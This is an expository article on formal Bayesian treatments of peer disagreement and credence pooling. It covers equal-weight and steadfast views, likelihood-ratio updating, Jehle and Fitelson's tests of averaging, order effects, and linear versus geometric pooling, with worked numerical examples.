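# Formal Bayesian models of peer disagreement and credence pooling

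## Peer disagreement and another person's credence as evidence

Peer disagreement is a problem in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and rational belief. It concerns how far, if at all, two people who are equally good at judging a question should change their opinions when they learn that they disagree. Bayesian models treat each person's opinion as a probability, called a *credence*, which measures their degree of belief in a claim from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Each model supplies a rule for how people should revise their credences. Credence pooling, a related subject that uses many of the same formulas, combines several people's credences into one.

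Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives an example that other philosophers have taken up many times. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. One of them does the sum in his head and becomes highly confident that each share is $43. Another does the same and becomes highly confident that it is $45. These two have divided many bills before. They usually agree, and when they don't, each turns out to be right as often as the other. Neither is unusually tired tonight, neither has drunk more wine, and neither felt more or less sure of the sum than usual. Christensen finds it quite clear that the first friend should become less confident of $43 and more confident of $45. He also thinks, though he grants that this is less obvious, that the two answers should end up with roughly equal credence. (That need not mean 0.5 each, since both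 friends may have slipped.)

The two friends are *epistemic peers*, a term philosophers use in a stricter and a looser sense. Cohen's *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* (2013) uses the stricter sense, in which peers have the same evidence and are equally good at reasoning from it. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) drops the requirement of shared evidence. A peer is then someone you take to have formed an opinion responsibly, on evidence and reasoning that probably differ from yours. Easwaran and colleagues doubt that anyone can say clearly when two people share evidence. Their example is a pair of chicken-sexers, workers who can tell male chicks from female ones but cannot explain how. Both look at the same chick, and one has credence 0.7 that it is male while the other has 0.9. For all they know, they are responding to different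 cues, and it is hard to see how anyone would divide the gap between their credences into a difference in evidence and a difference in judgment.

If you and your peer have the same evidence, her different credence is a sign that one of you has misjudged it. Otherwise, she may simply know something you don't.

On the *equal weight view*, you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. On a *steadfast* view, you may reasonably keep your original credence. Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes a spectrum of views, from giving the peer's opinion equal weight to giving it none. Kelly rejects equal weight. Suppose that the shared evidence supports your credence and that your peer has misread it. Kelly finds it odd that you should both have to make equally large revisions, as if the evidence itself no longer mattered. Cohen replies that you can act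 on your peer's mistake only if your evidence shows you that she made one. Your peer thinks that she is the one who read the evidence correctly, and you have no independent grounds for siding with yourself.

### Equal weight without averaging

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends equal weight with a horse-racing example. You and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a long series of close finishes and compare verdicts without learning the official results. Suppose that in each disagreement you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right. After enough disagreements, you could conclude just by comparing verdicts that your record was better than hers, and so that you were the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, and it would be absurd even if you had in fact judged the races better.

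Elga's own statement of the view is more careful than the slogan. When you find out that an advisor disagrees with you, your confidence in your own answer should match your prior probability of being the one who is right, on the condition that the two of you disagree in this way. "Prior" means setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed question and what you know of the advisor's reasoning. The condition includes whatever you have learned about the circumstances, such as how much coffee or scratch paper each of you has had. Elga likewise defines a peer as someone who, conditional on the two of you disagreeing, is as likely to be mistaken as you are.

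The result of Elga's formula depends on the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose that, for another restaurant bill, you get $28 and your friend gets $280, which seems insane to you. Before doing the sum, you might well have thought that if you disagreed and her answer seemed insane to you, you would probably be the one who was right. In that case, the formula lets you favour your own answer. But if she finds your answer equally insane, and each side has been right about half the time in past disagreements of that sort, the formula puts you back at even chances. Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, accepts equal weight but finds this last result deeply implausible, because you can just see that her answer is wrong.

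Elga's statement of the view does not mention averaging, and he says that the view does not in general call for it. Other writers have still read it as an averaging rule. On Kelly's reading, an agnostic with credence 0.5 that God exists and an atheist with credence 0.1 should both move to 0.3. On Cohen's, peers with credences of 0.8 and 0.2 should both move to 0.5. Easwaran and colleagues think the core of the view is a symmetry requirement that the rule give the same result if you and your peer swapped credences. Averaging meets this requirement, but so do many other rules.

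Elga also notes that his view would be the same as ordinary Bayesian updating if you conditioned on everything you had learned, including the details of your own reasoning. The two differ because his view requires you to leave out some of that information.

### One person's credence and a group's

The same formulas can serve two purposes. A person who hears a peer's credence wants to know how to revise her own, which Easwaran and colleagues call *updating*. A committee deciding on an investment wants a single probability to represent the group's opinion, which is *aggregation*. Aggregation doesn't require any member to change their credence. The committee can act on a probability of 0.6 while one member privately stays at 0.4 and another at 0.8.

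Aggregation and updating also differ in timing. Writers on aggregation commonly assume that the members of a group have already explained their reasons to one another and that nobody wishes to revise further. Updating happens before that point. Christensen's two diners, for example, have only just discovered that they disagree. A solution to one problem may still help with the other. Lehrer and Wagner proposed in 1981 that group members update on each other repeatedly until their credences converge, and that the group then adopt the shared credence as its opinion.

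### Conditioning on a report

The most direct Bayesian treatment of someone else's credence grew out of research on how officials and managers should use expert advice. Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, considered a decision maker who knows little about some quantity and has to combine the probabilities that several experts give her. He compared several methods, including formulas and procedures that involve feedback and group discussion. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, gave a fully Bayesian account in which the decision maker first sets down what she knows about the expert, then uses Bayesian inference to update her own opinion on the expert's.

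In 1976 Keeney and Raiffa named this approach *supra-Bayesian*, after the hypothetical decision maker to whom all the members of a group report. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, a 1995 review by Jacobs, describes it as treating expert opinions as data and combining them with a prior by Bayes' rule. In a disagreement between two people, you are the decision maker and your peer is the expert.

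Under *conditionalization*, your new credence in A after learning E, and nothing else, should be your old credence in A given E. Here E is the fact that your peer's credence in A is, say, 0.8. You can use her report as evidence without accepting that 0.8 is correct, just as you can treat a thermometer reading as a fact about the instrument and infer something about the temperature from it.

The calculation is easiest in *odds*, the probability of A divided by the probability of not-A. A credence of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a credence of 0.4 to odds of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Bayes' theorem then becomes a single multiplication:

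$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(\neg A)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid A)}{P(\text{report} \mid \neg A)}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable you thought her report was if A is true, divided by how probable you thought it was if A is false. Your new credence is the new odds divided by one plus those odds.

Let A be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. Your credence in A is 0.4, and your peer reports 0.8. Suppose that before hearing from her, you thought there was an 18% chance she would report 0.8 if A was true and an 8% chance if A was false. The likelihood ratio is 18/8, or 2.25. Multiplying your prior odds of 2/3 by this ratio gives 1.5, so your credence rises to 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

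Suppose your credence in rain is 0.4 on each of 1,000 evenings, and rain follows on 400 of them. Another person reports a credence of 0.8 on 72 of those 400 evenings and on 48 of the other 600. You therefore hear "0.8" on 120 evenings, and rain follows on 72 of them, or 60%.

The answer of 0.6 lies exactly halfway between the two credences, but only because of the 8%. Keep everything else in the example fixed, including the 18%, and vary that one number:

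| Chance of her saying 0.8 if the day will be dry | Likelihood ratio | Your new odds | Your new credence | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | where you started |
| 8% | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.60 | halfway |
| 4.5% | 4 | 2.67 | 0.73 | nearer to her |
| 3% | 6 | 4 | 0.80 | at her credence |
| 2% | 9 | 6 | 0.86 | beyond both |

A ratio of 1 gives the steadfast response, which would make sense if, for instance, you knew she had copied her figure from a forecast you had already taken into account. A ratio of 6 gives complete deference, which is how Elga describes treating a weather forecaster as an expert. Your probability for rain, given that hers is 60%, is also 60%, and the same goes for any other figure she might give. To reach 0.86, you have to think that she understates the probability of rain, perhaps because she seldom goes as high as 0.8 unless rain is very likely.

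The ratio can also fall below 1. If you thought her twice as likely to say 0.8 before a dry day as before a wet one, your credence would drop to 0.25. Elga also allows that a friend who has been wrong often enough on related questions can make you more confident by disagreeing with you, though such a friend would no longer be a peer.

Everyone in the table conditionalizes correctly, so a Bayesian can stand firm, meet halfway or defer. The dispute is then about what you should have expected your peer to say. Counting her as a peer does not determine what to expect, at least when the reports are credences. In the horse race, exactly one of two opposing verdicts is right, and Elga's condition gives each an even chance. But credences of 0.4 and 0.8 are not right or wrong in that way, and you can regard two forecasters as equally competent overall without settling how often one of them says 0.8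 before a dry day.

None of the ratios in the table corresponds to a fixed policy either. If you had started at 0.5, a ratio of 2.25 would have taken you to about 0.69, past the midpoint of 0.65, and a ratio of 4 would have produced complete deference. To always split the difference, you need likelihood ratios that vary with your own starting credence as well as with the report.

Bayesian models can differ on whether a decision maker should adopt a probability on which two forecasters agree. Clemen and Winkler compared a variety of these models in *Unanimity and Compromise Among Probability Forecasters* (1990), then fitted them to a large set of weather forecasts and checked them against the pattern in the data.

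### Why people look for simpler rules

To use the formula, you need prior credences about what your peer's credence will be. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of a professor from a distant university whom you have just met. Her position may be reason enough to treat her as a peer on the question, but you had no credences about her credences before meeting her. Without them, the likelihood ratio has no value, so you cannot update by conditionalization.

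The other problem is the number of credences you need. Two claims, A and B, give four possibilities: both are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. If your peer's credences come in steps of 0.25, she can divide a total credence of 1 among the four possibilities in 35 ways. You need a credence for each of those 35 reports in combination with each of the four possibilities, which makes 140 credences for just one peer and two claims. With two peers whose credences come in steps of 0.1, each peer has 286 possible reports, and the number of combinations exceeds 300,000.

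Morris had already tried to spare the decision maker the task of specifying likelihoods. In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977) he proved, for a single expert and a continuous quantity, that she should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities (roughly, ones that need no further correction) by her own and rescale the result. Clemen objected in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) that this rule cannot reflect her beliefs about how far her assessment and the expert's depend on each other, as they may when both have read the same charts. He argued that calibrating the expert properly requires her to account for that dependence, so she still faces the task Morris wanted to spare her.

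This objection applies to any shortcut that uses only the reported credences, since two pairs of people can report the same credences but differ in how much evidence they share. Easwaran and colleagues accept this, and regard conditionalization as the correct standard for anyone who has the conditional credences it requires. They offer their own multiplicative rule, Upco, as a heuristic for people who don't. The more familiar shortcut is the straight average, which gives 0.6 in the rain example. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) examined it as one way to make the equal weight view precise.

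## Jehle and Fitelson's tests of splitting the difference

Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, wanted an exact rule for what two peers should do when they find that their credences differ. They started with *straight averaging*. For every proposition on which the two are peers (a *peer proposition*), both adopt the midpoint of their credences. To test this rule and some variants, they took six conditions from the older literature on group probabilities:

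- *Probabilism*: each person's new credences obey the probability axioms. Over a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, for example, they sum to 1.
- *Conditionalization*: each person learns ordinary evidence by the Bayesian rule, and this *commutes* with adjusting to the peer. You end up with the same credences whether you learn p and then adjust to your peer, or adjust first and then learn p.
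- *Unanimity*: adjusting creates no new disagreement about peer propositions on which the two already agreed.
- *Agreement*: after adjusting, the two have the same credence in every peer proposition.
- *Irrelevance of alternatives*: your new credence in a peer proposition depends only on the two old credences in that same proposition.
- *Preservation of conditional independence and dependence*: if both people think that p has no bearing on q, or that p counts against q, they still think so afterwards. The same goes for what they think conditional on some third proposition.

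Jehle and Fitelson treat probabilism, conditionalization and unanimity as basic. Probabilism and conditionalization are part of the Bayesian framework, and unanimity is basic because it would be odd for a view about reducing disagreement to increase it. They regard the other three as optional. Agreement seems natural for an equal weight view, but they end up unsure whether a Bayesian has to accept it.

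### Two conditions that produce a dictator

Jehle and Fitelson cite a 1984 result by Wagner, which shows that any method of forming group credences that satisfies both irrelevance of alternatives and preservation makes one member a dictator. The group adopts that member's credences whatever the others think.

Lehrer and Wagner (1983) give a short proof of a result of this kind in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*. They assume that there are at least three possibilities, and that the group gives credence 0 to any possibility to which every member gives 0. Together with irrelevance of alternatives, these assumptions imply that the group's credences are a weighted average of its members' credences, with the same weights for every possibility. If the group must also preserve independence, one member gets all the weight.

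To see how, take a three-horse race. One member, whose weight is w, gives horses 1, 2 and 3 credences of 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Everyone else gives them 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Now consider "1 or 2 wins" and "2 or 3 wins", which are both true only if horse 2 wins. Each member gives one of these claims credence 1 and the other 1/2, and gives horse 2 credence 1/2, so each member regards the two claims as independent. The group's credences in them are 1 − w/2 and 1/2 + w/2, and for the group to regard them as independent too, we need

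$$\left(1-\frac{w}{2}\right)\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{w}{2}\right)=\frac{1}{2}$$

The only solutions are w = 0 and w = 1. With two members and equal weights, the left side is 0.5625. Since the weights sum to 1, at least one member has a weight above 0, and that weight must be 1.

Lehrer and Wagner respond by dropping the requirement that independence be preserved. Suppose a bettor has credences of 1/9, 2/9 and 4/9 that horses 1, 2 and 3, in a larger field, will win. "1 or 2 wins" and "2 or 3 wins" then happen to be independent, but the bettor is unlikely to care about this, and Lehrer and Wagner see no reason why a group should. They were replying to Laddaga, who held that theory usually settles in advance which events are independent, and they grant that it does in some cases, such as repeated trials.

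Jehle and Fitelson would rather keep preservation and drop irrelevance of alternatives. Whether p bears on q can reflect what a person counts as evidence for what, and they think a peer's opinion shouldn't change this when both people agree about it. They also give an example from decision theory, Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both it and a second box containing a small sum. The closed box holds $1 million only if someone predicted that you would take it alone. The usual argument for taking both boxes is that, given any hypothesis about what causes what, your choice has no bearing on what is in the closed box. Without preservation, disagreeing with a peer about some of the probabilities could be enough to move you from taking both boxes to taking one, even though you agreed about the causes.

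### The worked example

Suppose that two people, Ruth and Sam, have credences about two claims, p and q:

| Possibility | Ruth | Sam | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| p & q | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| p & ¬q | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| ¬p & q | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| ¬p & ¬q | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

The midpoints sum to 1, so averaging every row satisfies the probability axioms. Suppose instead that Ruth and Sam are peers only about p & q and p & ¬q. Both then adopt 0.325 and 0.225 for these. If they leave their other credences unchanged, Ruth's credences sum to 1.25 and Sam's to 0.75, so both violate the axioms.

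To repair this, Jehle and Fitelson add a *minimal change* clause, which requires each person to shift their remaining credences by the smallest distance that restores a total of 1. Ruth subtracts 0.125 from each of hers, leaving 0.175 and 0.275. Sam adds 0.125 to each of his, giving 0.275 and 0.175. Jehle and Fitelson use ordinary geometric distance, but say that nothing important depends on this choice.

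As a side effect, the repair changes how likely Sam thinks q is if p is false, although Ruth isn't his peer on that question. He used to think q was three times as likely to be true as false in that case, and now he thinks it is about 1.6 times as likely. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) suggest Jeffrey conditionalization instead, which would keep the three-to-one ratio and give Sam a credence of 0.3375 that p is false and q is true, and 0.1125 that both are false.

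Now suppose that Ruth and Sam are also peers about p and about q, and that they would still be peers about q if they learned that p was true. Averaging fixes all four rows at the midpoints, so there is nothing to repair. If they average and then learn p, their credence in q becomes 0.325/0.55, or 0.591. If they learn p first, Ruth's credence in q becomes 0.1/0.3, or 0.333, and Sam's becomes 0.55/0.8, or 0.6875, which average to 0.510. Straight averaging therefore fails to commute with conditionalization, and the minimal change clause doesn't help.

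The two answers differ because averaging first gives Sam more influence over q. Write r for Ruth's credences and s for Sam's. Averaging and then learning p gives

$$\frac{r(p)\,r(q\mid p)+s(p)\,s(q\mid p)}{r(p)+s(p)}$$

Sam gave p a credence of 0.8 and Ruth gave it 0.3, so his opinion about q gets a weight of 8/11 and hers gets 3/11. This weighted average equals the straight average only if they had the same credence in p, or would have had the same credence in q after learning p.

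Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus in Motion*, prove that averaging does commute with learning when people learn only things to which they had all given the same probability. In their example, three people each have credence 0.7 that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions, but they disagree about whether the country needs new immigration policies. When they learn that the strain is real, their average credence in the need for new policies is 0.667, whether they average before or after learning it.

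Averaging also reverses Ruth and Sam's shared view that p counts slightly against q. On learning p, Ruth's credence in q would fall from 0.4 to 0.333 and Sam's from 0.7 to 0.6875. (The paper misprints Sam's second figure as 0.5909.) After averaging, learning p would raise their shared credence in q from 0.55 to 0.591. The averaged credences are the ones you would have if a fair coin toss had determined whether to trust Ruth's figures or Sam's. Learning p would then make it more likely that the toss had selected Sam's, and Sam thinks q is probable.

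### Coming close to the midpoint

Christensen had written only that he should come close to splitting the difference, so Jehle and Fitelson next try rules that require only approximate splitting. The weakest requires each person's new credence in a peer proposition to lie within a tolerance ε of the midpoint of the two old credences and strictly between them. The new credences must also satisfy probabilism and conditionalization.

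For Ruth and Sam, Jehle and Fitelson report that this is possible only if ε is greater than 1/16, or 0.0625, so a tolerance of 0.05 would be too strict. They found other examples in which ε has to exceed 0.1. The calculations behind these figures are in a companion notebook, not in the paper. In models of this size, preserving independence and dependence never requires a larger ε. Irrelevance of alternatives fails, because many new credences lie close enough to the midpoint and the two old credences don't determine which one to adopt.

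Under this rule, the peers' credences can still differ noticeably. If the midpoint is 0.6 and ε is 0.07, one peer can end up at 0.54 and the other at 0.66. Jehle and Fitelson therefore consider also requiring the peers to end up close to each other. If the peers start at 0.4 and 0.8, and adopting 0.6 would violate one of the basic conditions, they could meet this requirement in two ways. They could both adopt 0.65, which makes them agree but moves one by 0.25 and the other by only 0.15. Or they could adopt 0.57 and 0.63, which moves each by 0.17 but leaves them disagreeing. They can agree fully and move equally far only if both adopt the exact midpoint. Jehle and Fitelson leave the choice between full agreement and equal movement to defenders of equal weight.

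Their summary shows which conditions each rule can always satisfy, provided that ε is large enough for the approximate rules:

| Condition | Straight averaging | Averaging with minimal change | Approximate, full agreement | Approximate, equal movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilism | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Conditionalization | no | no | yes | yes |
| Unanimity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Agreement | yes | yes | yes | no |
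| Equal movement | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Irrelevance of alternatives | yes | yes | no | no |
| Preservation | no | no | yes | yes |

Jehle and Fitelson don't defend any of these rules, and call the approximate ones tenable but not necessarily desirable. They also worked only with models that have two atomic propositions, like p and q here, because the calculations grow exponentially with the number of propositions. These models are enough to refute straight averaging, since that takes only one counterexample. They give weaker support to the approximate rules, which might need a much larger ε, or fail altogether, when people have opinions about more than two atomic propositions.

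They also leave open which propositions two people are peers about. The first part of the example requires Ruth and Sam to be peers about p & q but not about q, and Jehle and Fitelson borrow a case from Christensen to show that this can happen. You and I might be equally good at spotting flying animals, and equally good at spotting flying mammals, because I can recognize a bat. But you know whether whales and platypuses are mammals and I don't, so we aren't peers about what is a mammal. Jehle and Fitelson knew of no defender of equal weight who had discussed such cases, and they admit that a worked-out account might make some of their examples irrelevant.

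The larger limitation is that Jehle and Fitelson test only averaging and rules close to it. Someone who holds the equal weight view without proposing to average credences, as Elga says he does, can accept all of their results.

### Whether the order should matter

Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, argues that Elga's view has the same problem with order. Two peers know that a coin is either fair or certain to land heads every time. One has credence 0.8 that it is biased and the other has 0.2. If they compare opinions first, both move to 0.5, and when the coin then lands heads, they move to 0.667. If they see the coin land heads first, their credences become 0.889 and 0.333, which average to 0.611. The gap between the two results grows with the disagreement. If the peers start from 0.99 and 0.01, they still reach 0.667 by comparing first, but they reach 0.507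 by seeing the toss first.

Wilson thinks we might accept this if one event always came before the other, but sometimes the disagreement is itself the evidence. Suppose two peers wonder whether they disagree about more than one thing, and their credences are 0.1 and 0.9. When they compare credences, they discover one disagreement, which should make both more confident that there are others. They now have to average and conditionalize at the same time, and they have no more reason to do one first than the other. Wilson considers stipulating an order but finds this ad hoc. Staffel examines a similar repair for a compromise rule of Moss's. In this repair, people agree on an order by considering how accurate they expect the results to be, but Staffel shows that such agreements aren't stable over time.

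Gardiner argues in *The Commutativity of Evidence* that, even without outside evidence, the order in which you meet several peers can matter. If you start with a credence of 0.2 and split the difference with a peer at 0.6 and then with one at 0.8, you end at 0.6. If you meet them in the reverse order, you end at 0.55.

It is less clear that any of this applies to Elga. Wilson points out that Elga's formula, read literally, is ordinary conditionalization. He still takes Elga to be committed to averaging, because Elga's reason for not always averaging is that you may regard someone as a peer on only some issues, and because Elga offers no other way to arrive at a credence. But if the formula is conditionalization, the problem disappears, because, as Jehle and Fitelson note, two conditionalizations give the same result in either order. In the coin case, a peer who reports 0.333 after seeing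 heads must have had a credence of 0.2 before the toss. Someone who treats her report as evidence can take this into account, whereas someone who averages uses whichever number she gives. Weber (2021), in *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition*, holds that conditionalization can't model the response to a peer's disagreement, so this defense of Elga is disputed.

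Russell and colleagues give a betting argument that the order should make no difference. Half of a company's board give an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance. The other half reverse these figures, and everyone regards the two ventures as independent. Each member then has credence 5/9 that exactly one factory will succeed. The board always acts on its members' average credence, so it pays $20,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 if exactly one succeeds. Then the anvil factory fails. The members' credences in the balloon factory's success still average 1/2, so the board pays $18,000 for another bet, which returns $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board has spent $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the board would have lost the same $1,000 by making a matching bet that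 the balloon factory would succeed too.

The board loses money because it averages again after the news. If it had instead conditionalized its original averages on the news, it would have given the balloon factory a 5/9 chance and refused the second bet. Two friends who split the difference once and conditionalize from then on would also refuse it. Russell and colleagues accept that the argument is more straightforward for a board than for peers.

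Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, thinks the order of averaging and conditionalizing should sometimes matter. One expert gives a 0.9 probability to there being no disease outbreak and 0.1 to a mild one. Another is certain of a severe outbreak. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so the first becomes certain that it is mild and the second remains certain that it is severe. Averaging their opinions now gives each possibility 0.5, but averaging before conditionalizing gives a mild outbreak only about 0.09. Yang thinks your credence in a mild outbreak should be below 0.5, because the expert who now predicts one had thought any outbreak unlikely and has turned out to be a poor forecaster. Yang would require the two orders to give the same result only when the experts agreed beforehand on the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out, and straight averaging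 meets this weaker requirement.

The same applies to Ruth and Sam, since Sam gave p a much higher credence than Ruth did. If the truth of p is a reason to trust Sam more about q, then they don't remain peers about q after learning p, and Jehle and Fitelson's test doesn't apply to them. If being right about p is no evidence of who judges q better, the test applies and averaging fails it.

Requiring commuting in every case means giving up more than averaging. Russell and colleagues show that commuting and irrelevance of alternatives together produce a dictator, so Jehle and Fitelson would have had to drop irrelevance of alternatives even if they had not cared about preservation. Shogenji's *My way or her way* describes a related conflict for views that weight people's opinions by their competence. The probability axioms require weighted arithmetic means, while conditionalization requires weighted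 geometric means.

A commuting rule can require two people to abandon a credence they share. In another three-horse race, one person gives horses 1, 2 and 3 credences of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and a peer gives them 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. A rule that treats both people alike, and all the horses alike, must give horses 1 and 2 equal credence. Now suppose that horse 1 drops out and both people conditionalize. One person's credences in horses 2 and 3 become 2/3 and 1/3, and the other's become 1/3 and 2/3, so the rule must also give these two horses equal credence. If the order of pooling and conditionalizing is not to matter, the rule must therefore have given each horse 1/3 before horse 1 dropped out, although both people had given horse 3 only 2/7. Jehle and Fitelson's version of unanimity allows this, because the two people still agree about horse 3 afterwards. Russell and colleagues use a stricter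 version, on which peers keep any credence they already share. They prove that for two people, no rule can satisfy this version while also commuting and treating both people alike.

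## Linear and geometric pooling compared

The straight average that Jehle and Fitelson tested belongs to a family of rules called *linear pooling*. Suppose that n people have credences P₁ to Pₙ, and give each person a fixed weight, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1. Their pooled credence in any proposition A is

$$L(A)=w_1P_1(A)+\dots+w_nP_n(A)$$

*Geometric pooling* uses the same kind of weights, but as exponents. It starts from a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and gives each possibility s the credence

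$$G(s)=\frac{P_1(s)^{w_1}\times\dots\times P_n(s)^{w_n}}{\sum_t P_1(t)^{w_1}\times\dots\times P_n(t)^{w_n}}$$

The denominator adds up the same product for every possibility t, so that the pooled credences sum to 1. The pooled credence in a broader claim is the sum of the pooled credences in the possibilities that make it true.

If two people with equal weights have credences of 0.4 and 0.8 in rain, linear pooling gives 0.60. Geometric pooling takes the square root of 0.4 × 0.8 for rain, which is 0.566, and of 0.6 × 0.2 for no rain, which is 0.346. It then divides 0.566 by the sum of the two, giving a pooled credence in rain of about 0.62.

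### One proposition at a time

The two rules differ more clearly when there are at least three possibilities. Aczél and Wagner in 1980, and McConway in 1981, proved that only linear pooling then meets two conditions. The first, irrelevance of alternatives, is that the pooled credence in a proposition depends only on people's credences in that proposition. The second is that people who agree about everything keep their credences.

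To see why, let A and B be two of the three possibilities. The pooled credence in "A or B" must equal the sum of the pooled credences in A and B. But it can depend only on each person's credence in "A or B", which is the sum of that person's credences in A and B. So pooling these sums must give the same result as summing the pooled credences, and for numbers between 0 and 1 only weighted sums have this property. With just two possibilities, "A or B" is certain, so the argument doesn't apply, and geometric pooling meets both conditions too.

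In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) see practical advantages in requiring a group's credence in a proposition to depend only on its members' credences in that proposition. A committee can split a large problem into small ones, and nobody can shift its credence in snow by adding hail to the agenda. They find the condition less plausible for artificial compounds such as "snow or wind", because the group's credence would have to ignore what its members think about snow and about wind.

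With geometric pooling, the pooled credence in a possibility can depend on how finely people divide the other possibilities. Suppose that one person has credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in three possibilities, and another has 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The geometric averages are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to only 0.9 because the geometric average of two different credences is lower than their arithmetic average. Rescaling the averages to sum to 1 raises the pooled credence in the first possibility to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, although both people said 0.5. If they had treated the second and third possibilities as one, the pooled credence in the first would have stayed at 0.5.

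In geometric pooling, a credence of 0 acts as a veto, since anything multiplied by 0 is 0. If every possibility gets a 0 from someone, the rule gives no answer. This happens in Yang's outbreak case, where one expert rules out a severe outbreak and the other is certain of one. Dietrich and List avoid the problem by applying the rule only to people who give every possibility a credence above 0.

### Two coins

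Suppose two people are about to watch two coins being tossed. One gives each coin a 1/3 chance of landing heads, the other gives each a 2/3 chance, and both treat the tosses as independent.

| Result | First person | Second person | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/9 | 4/9 | 5/18 | 1/4 |
| Heads, tails | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/18 | 1/4 |
| Tails, heads | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/18 | 1/4 |
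| Tails, tails | 4/9 | 1/9 | 5/18 | 1/4 |

In the linear pool, the coins are more likely to match than to differ. If the two people average their credences and then see the first coin land heads, their credence that the second will land heads rises from 1/2 to 5/9. If they see the first toss before averaging, neither changes their mind about the second coin, and they average 1/3 and 2/3 to get 1/2. With geometric pooling, they get 1/2 whether they pool before or after seeing the first toss.

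For any two people who regard X and Y as independent, the linear pool's credence in "X and Y" differs from the product of its credences in X and in Y by

$$w_1w_2\,[P_1(X)-P_2(X)]\,[P_1(Y)-P_2(Y)]$$

Here that is 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/36. It is zero only if one person has all the weight or the two agree about X or about Y.

Geometric pooling commutes with learning if everyone agrees on how probable the evidence is under each possibility. Apart from rescaling, learning the evidence multiplies each person's credence in a possibility s by E(s), the probability of the evidence under s. Pooling then raises these factors to the powers w₁ to wₙ and multiplies them together. Because the powers sum to 1, the product is E(s), the same factor that would apply if the group had pooled first.

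Geometric pooling doesn't always preserve independence, however. Suppose two people both think that two coins are fair and independent, and that a bell may ring if both land heads. One gives the bell a 90% chance of ringing in that case, and the other gives it 10%. If they pool over the five possibilities (two heads with the bell, two heads without it, and the other three outcomes), their disagreement about the bell lowers the pooled credence in two heads from 1/4 to 1/6. Learning that the first coin landed heads then lowers the pooled credence that the second did from 0.44 to 0.375.

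In *Opinion Pooling* (2025), a recent survey of the field, Elkin and Pettigrew agree with Yang that failure to commute is not a decisive objection to averaging, since the person who expected the evidence should now get more weight. Averaging before the toss does this automatically, because the first head raises that person's weight to 2/3 and lowers the other's to 1/3. Elkin and Pettigrew are more worried about lost independence, since it can lead a group to accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But in the coin example, the first head raises the credence in a second head to 5/9 because it shifts weight towards the person who expects heads, so it is hard to welcome that shift and object to the resulting loss of independence.

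### Meeting several peers

Gardiner's problem is that if you average with each peer in turn, your final credence depends on the order in which you meet them. With two peers, the second gets half the weight, while you and the first get a quarter each. If you start at 0.3 and meet a peer at 0.5 and then one at 0.8, you end at 0.6, but if you meet them in the reverse order, you end at 0.525. Geometric pooling has the same problem when done one peer at a time, giving 0.62 and 0.53.

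A defender of equal weight such as Cohen can reply that this isn't equal weight, and that you should average the three original credences instead, which gives 0.533 in either order. The arithmetic seems right to me, but this method requires you to remember how you reached your current credence as well as what it is.

### Deferring to two experts

A more serious problem arises if you would defer completely to either of two people on their own. Let X and Y be the probabilities of rain that two forecasters, Al and Bert, will give tomorrow. Suppose that if you heard only Al's forecast, you would adopt it, and likewise for Bert's. If you heard both, you would take a weighted average, αX + βY, with fixed positive weights that sum to 1. These policies are jointly consistent only if you are certain that Al and Bert will agree.

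To prove this, suppose you have heard only Al's forecast. Your credence in rain is X, and it must equal the credence you expect to have after hearing Bert as well:

$$X=\alpha X+\beta\,E[Y\mid X]$$

Since α + β = 1, it follows that E[Y|X] = X: whatever Al says, you expect Bert to say the same on average. By the same reasoning, E[X|Y] = Y. The first equation implies that E[XY] = E[X²], and the second that E[XY] = E[Y²]. Therefore

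$$E[(X-Y)^2]=E[X^2]-2E[XY]+E[Y^2]=0$$

A square is never negative, so its average can be zero only if X and Y are equal with probability 1.

Gallow's *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* gives this proof and applies it to peers by treating you as one of the two forecasters. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (*Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, 1995) had already reached the result for experts who start with your probabilities and then learn more than you. They also allowed some weight for the starting probability and showed that the three weights can't all be positive.

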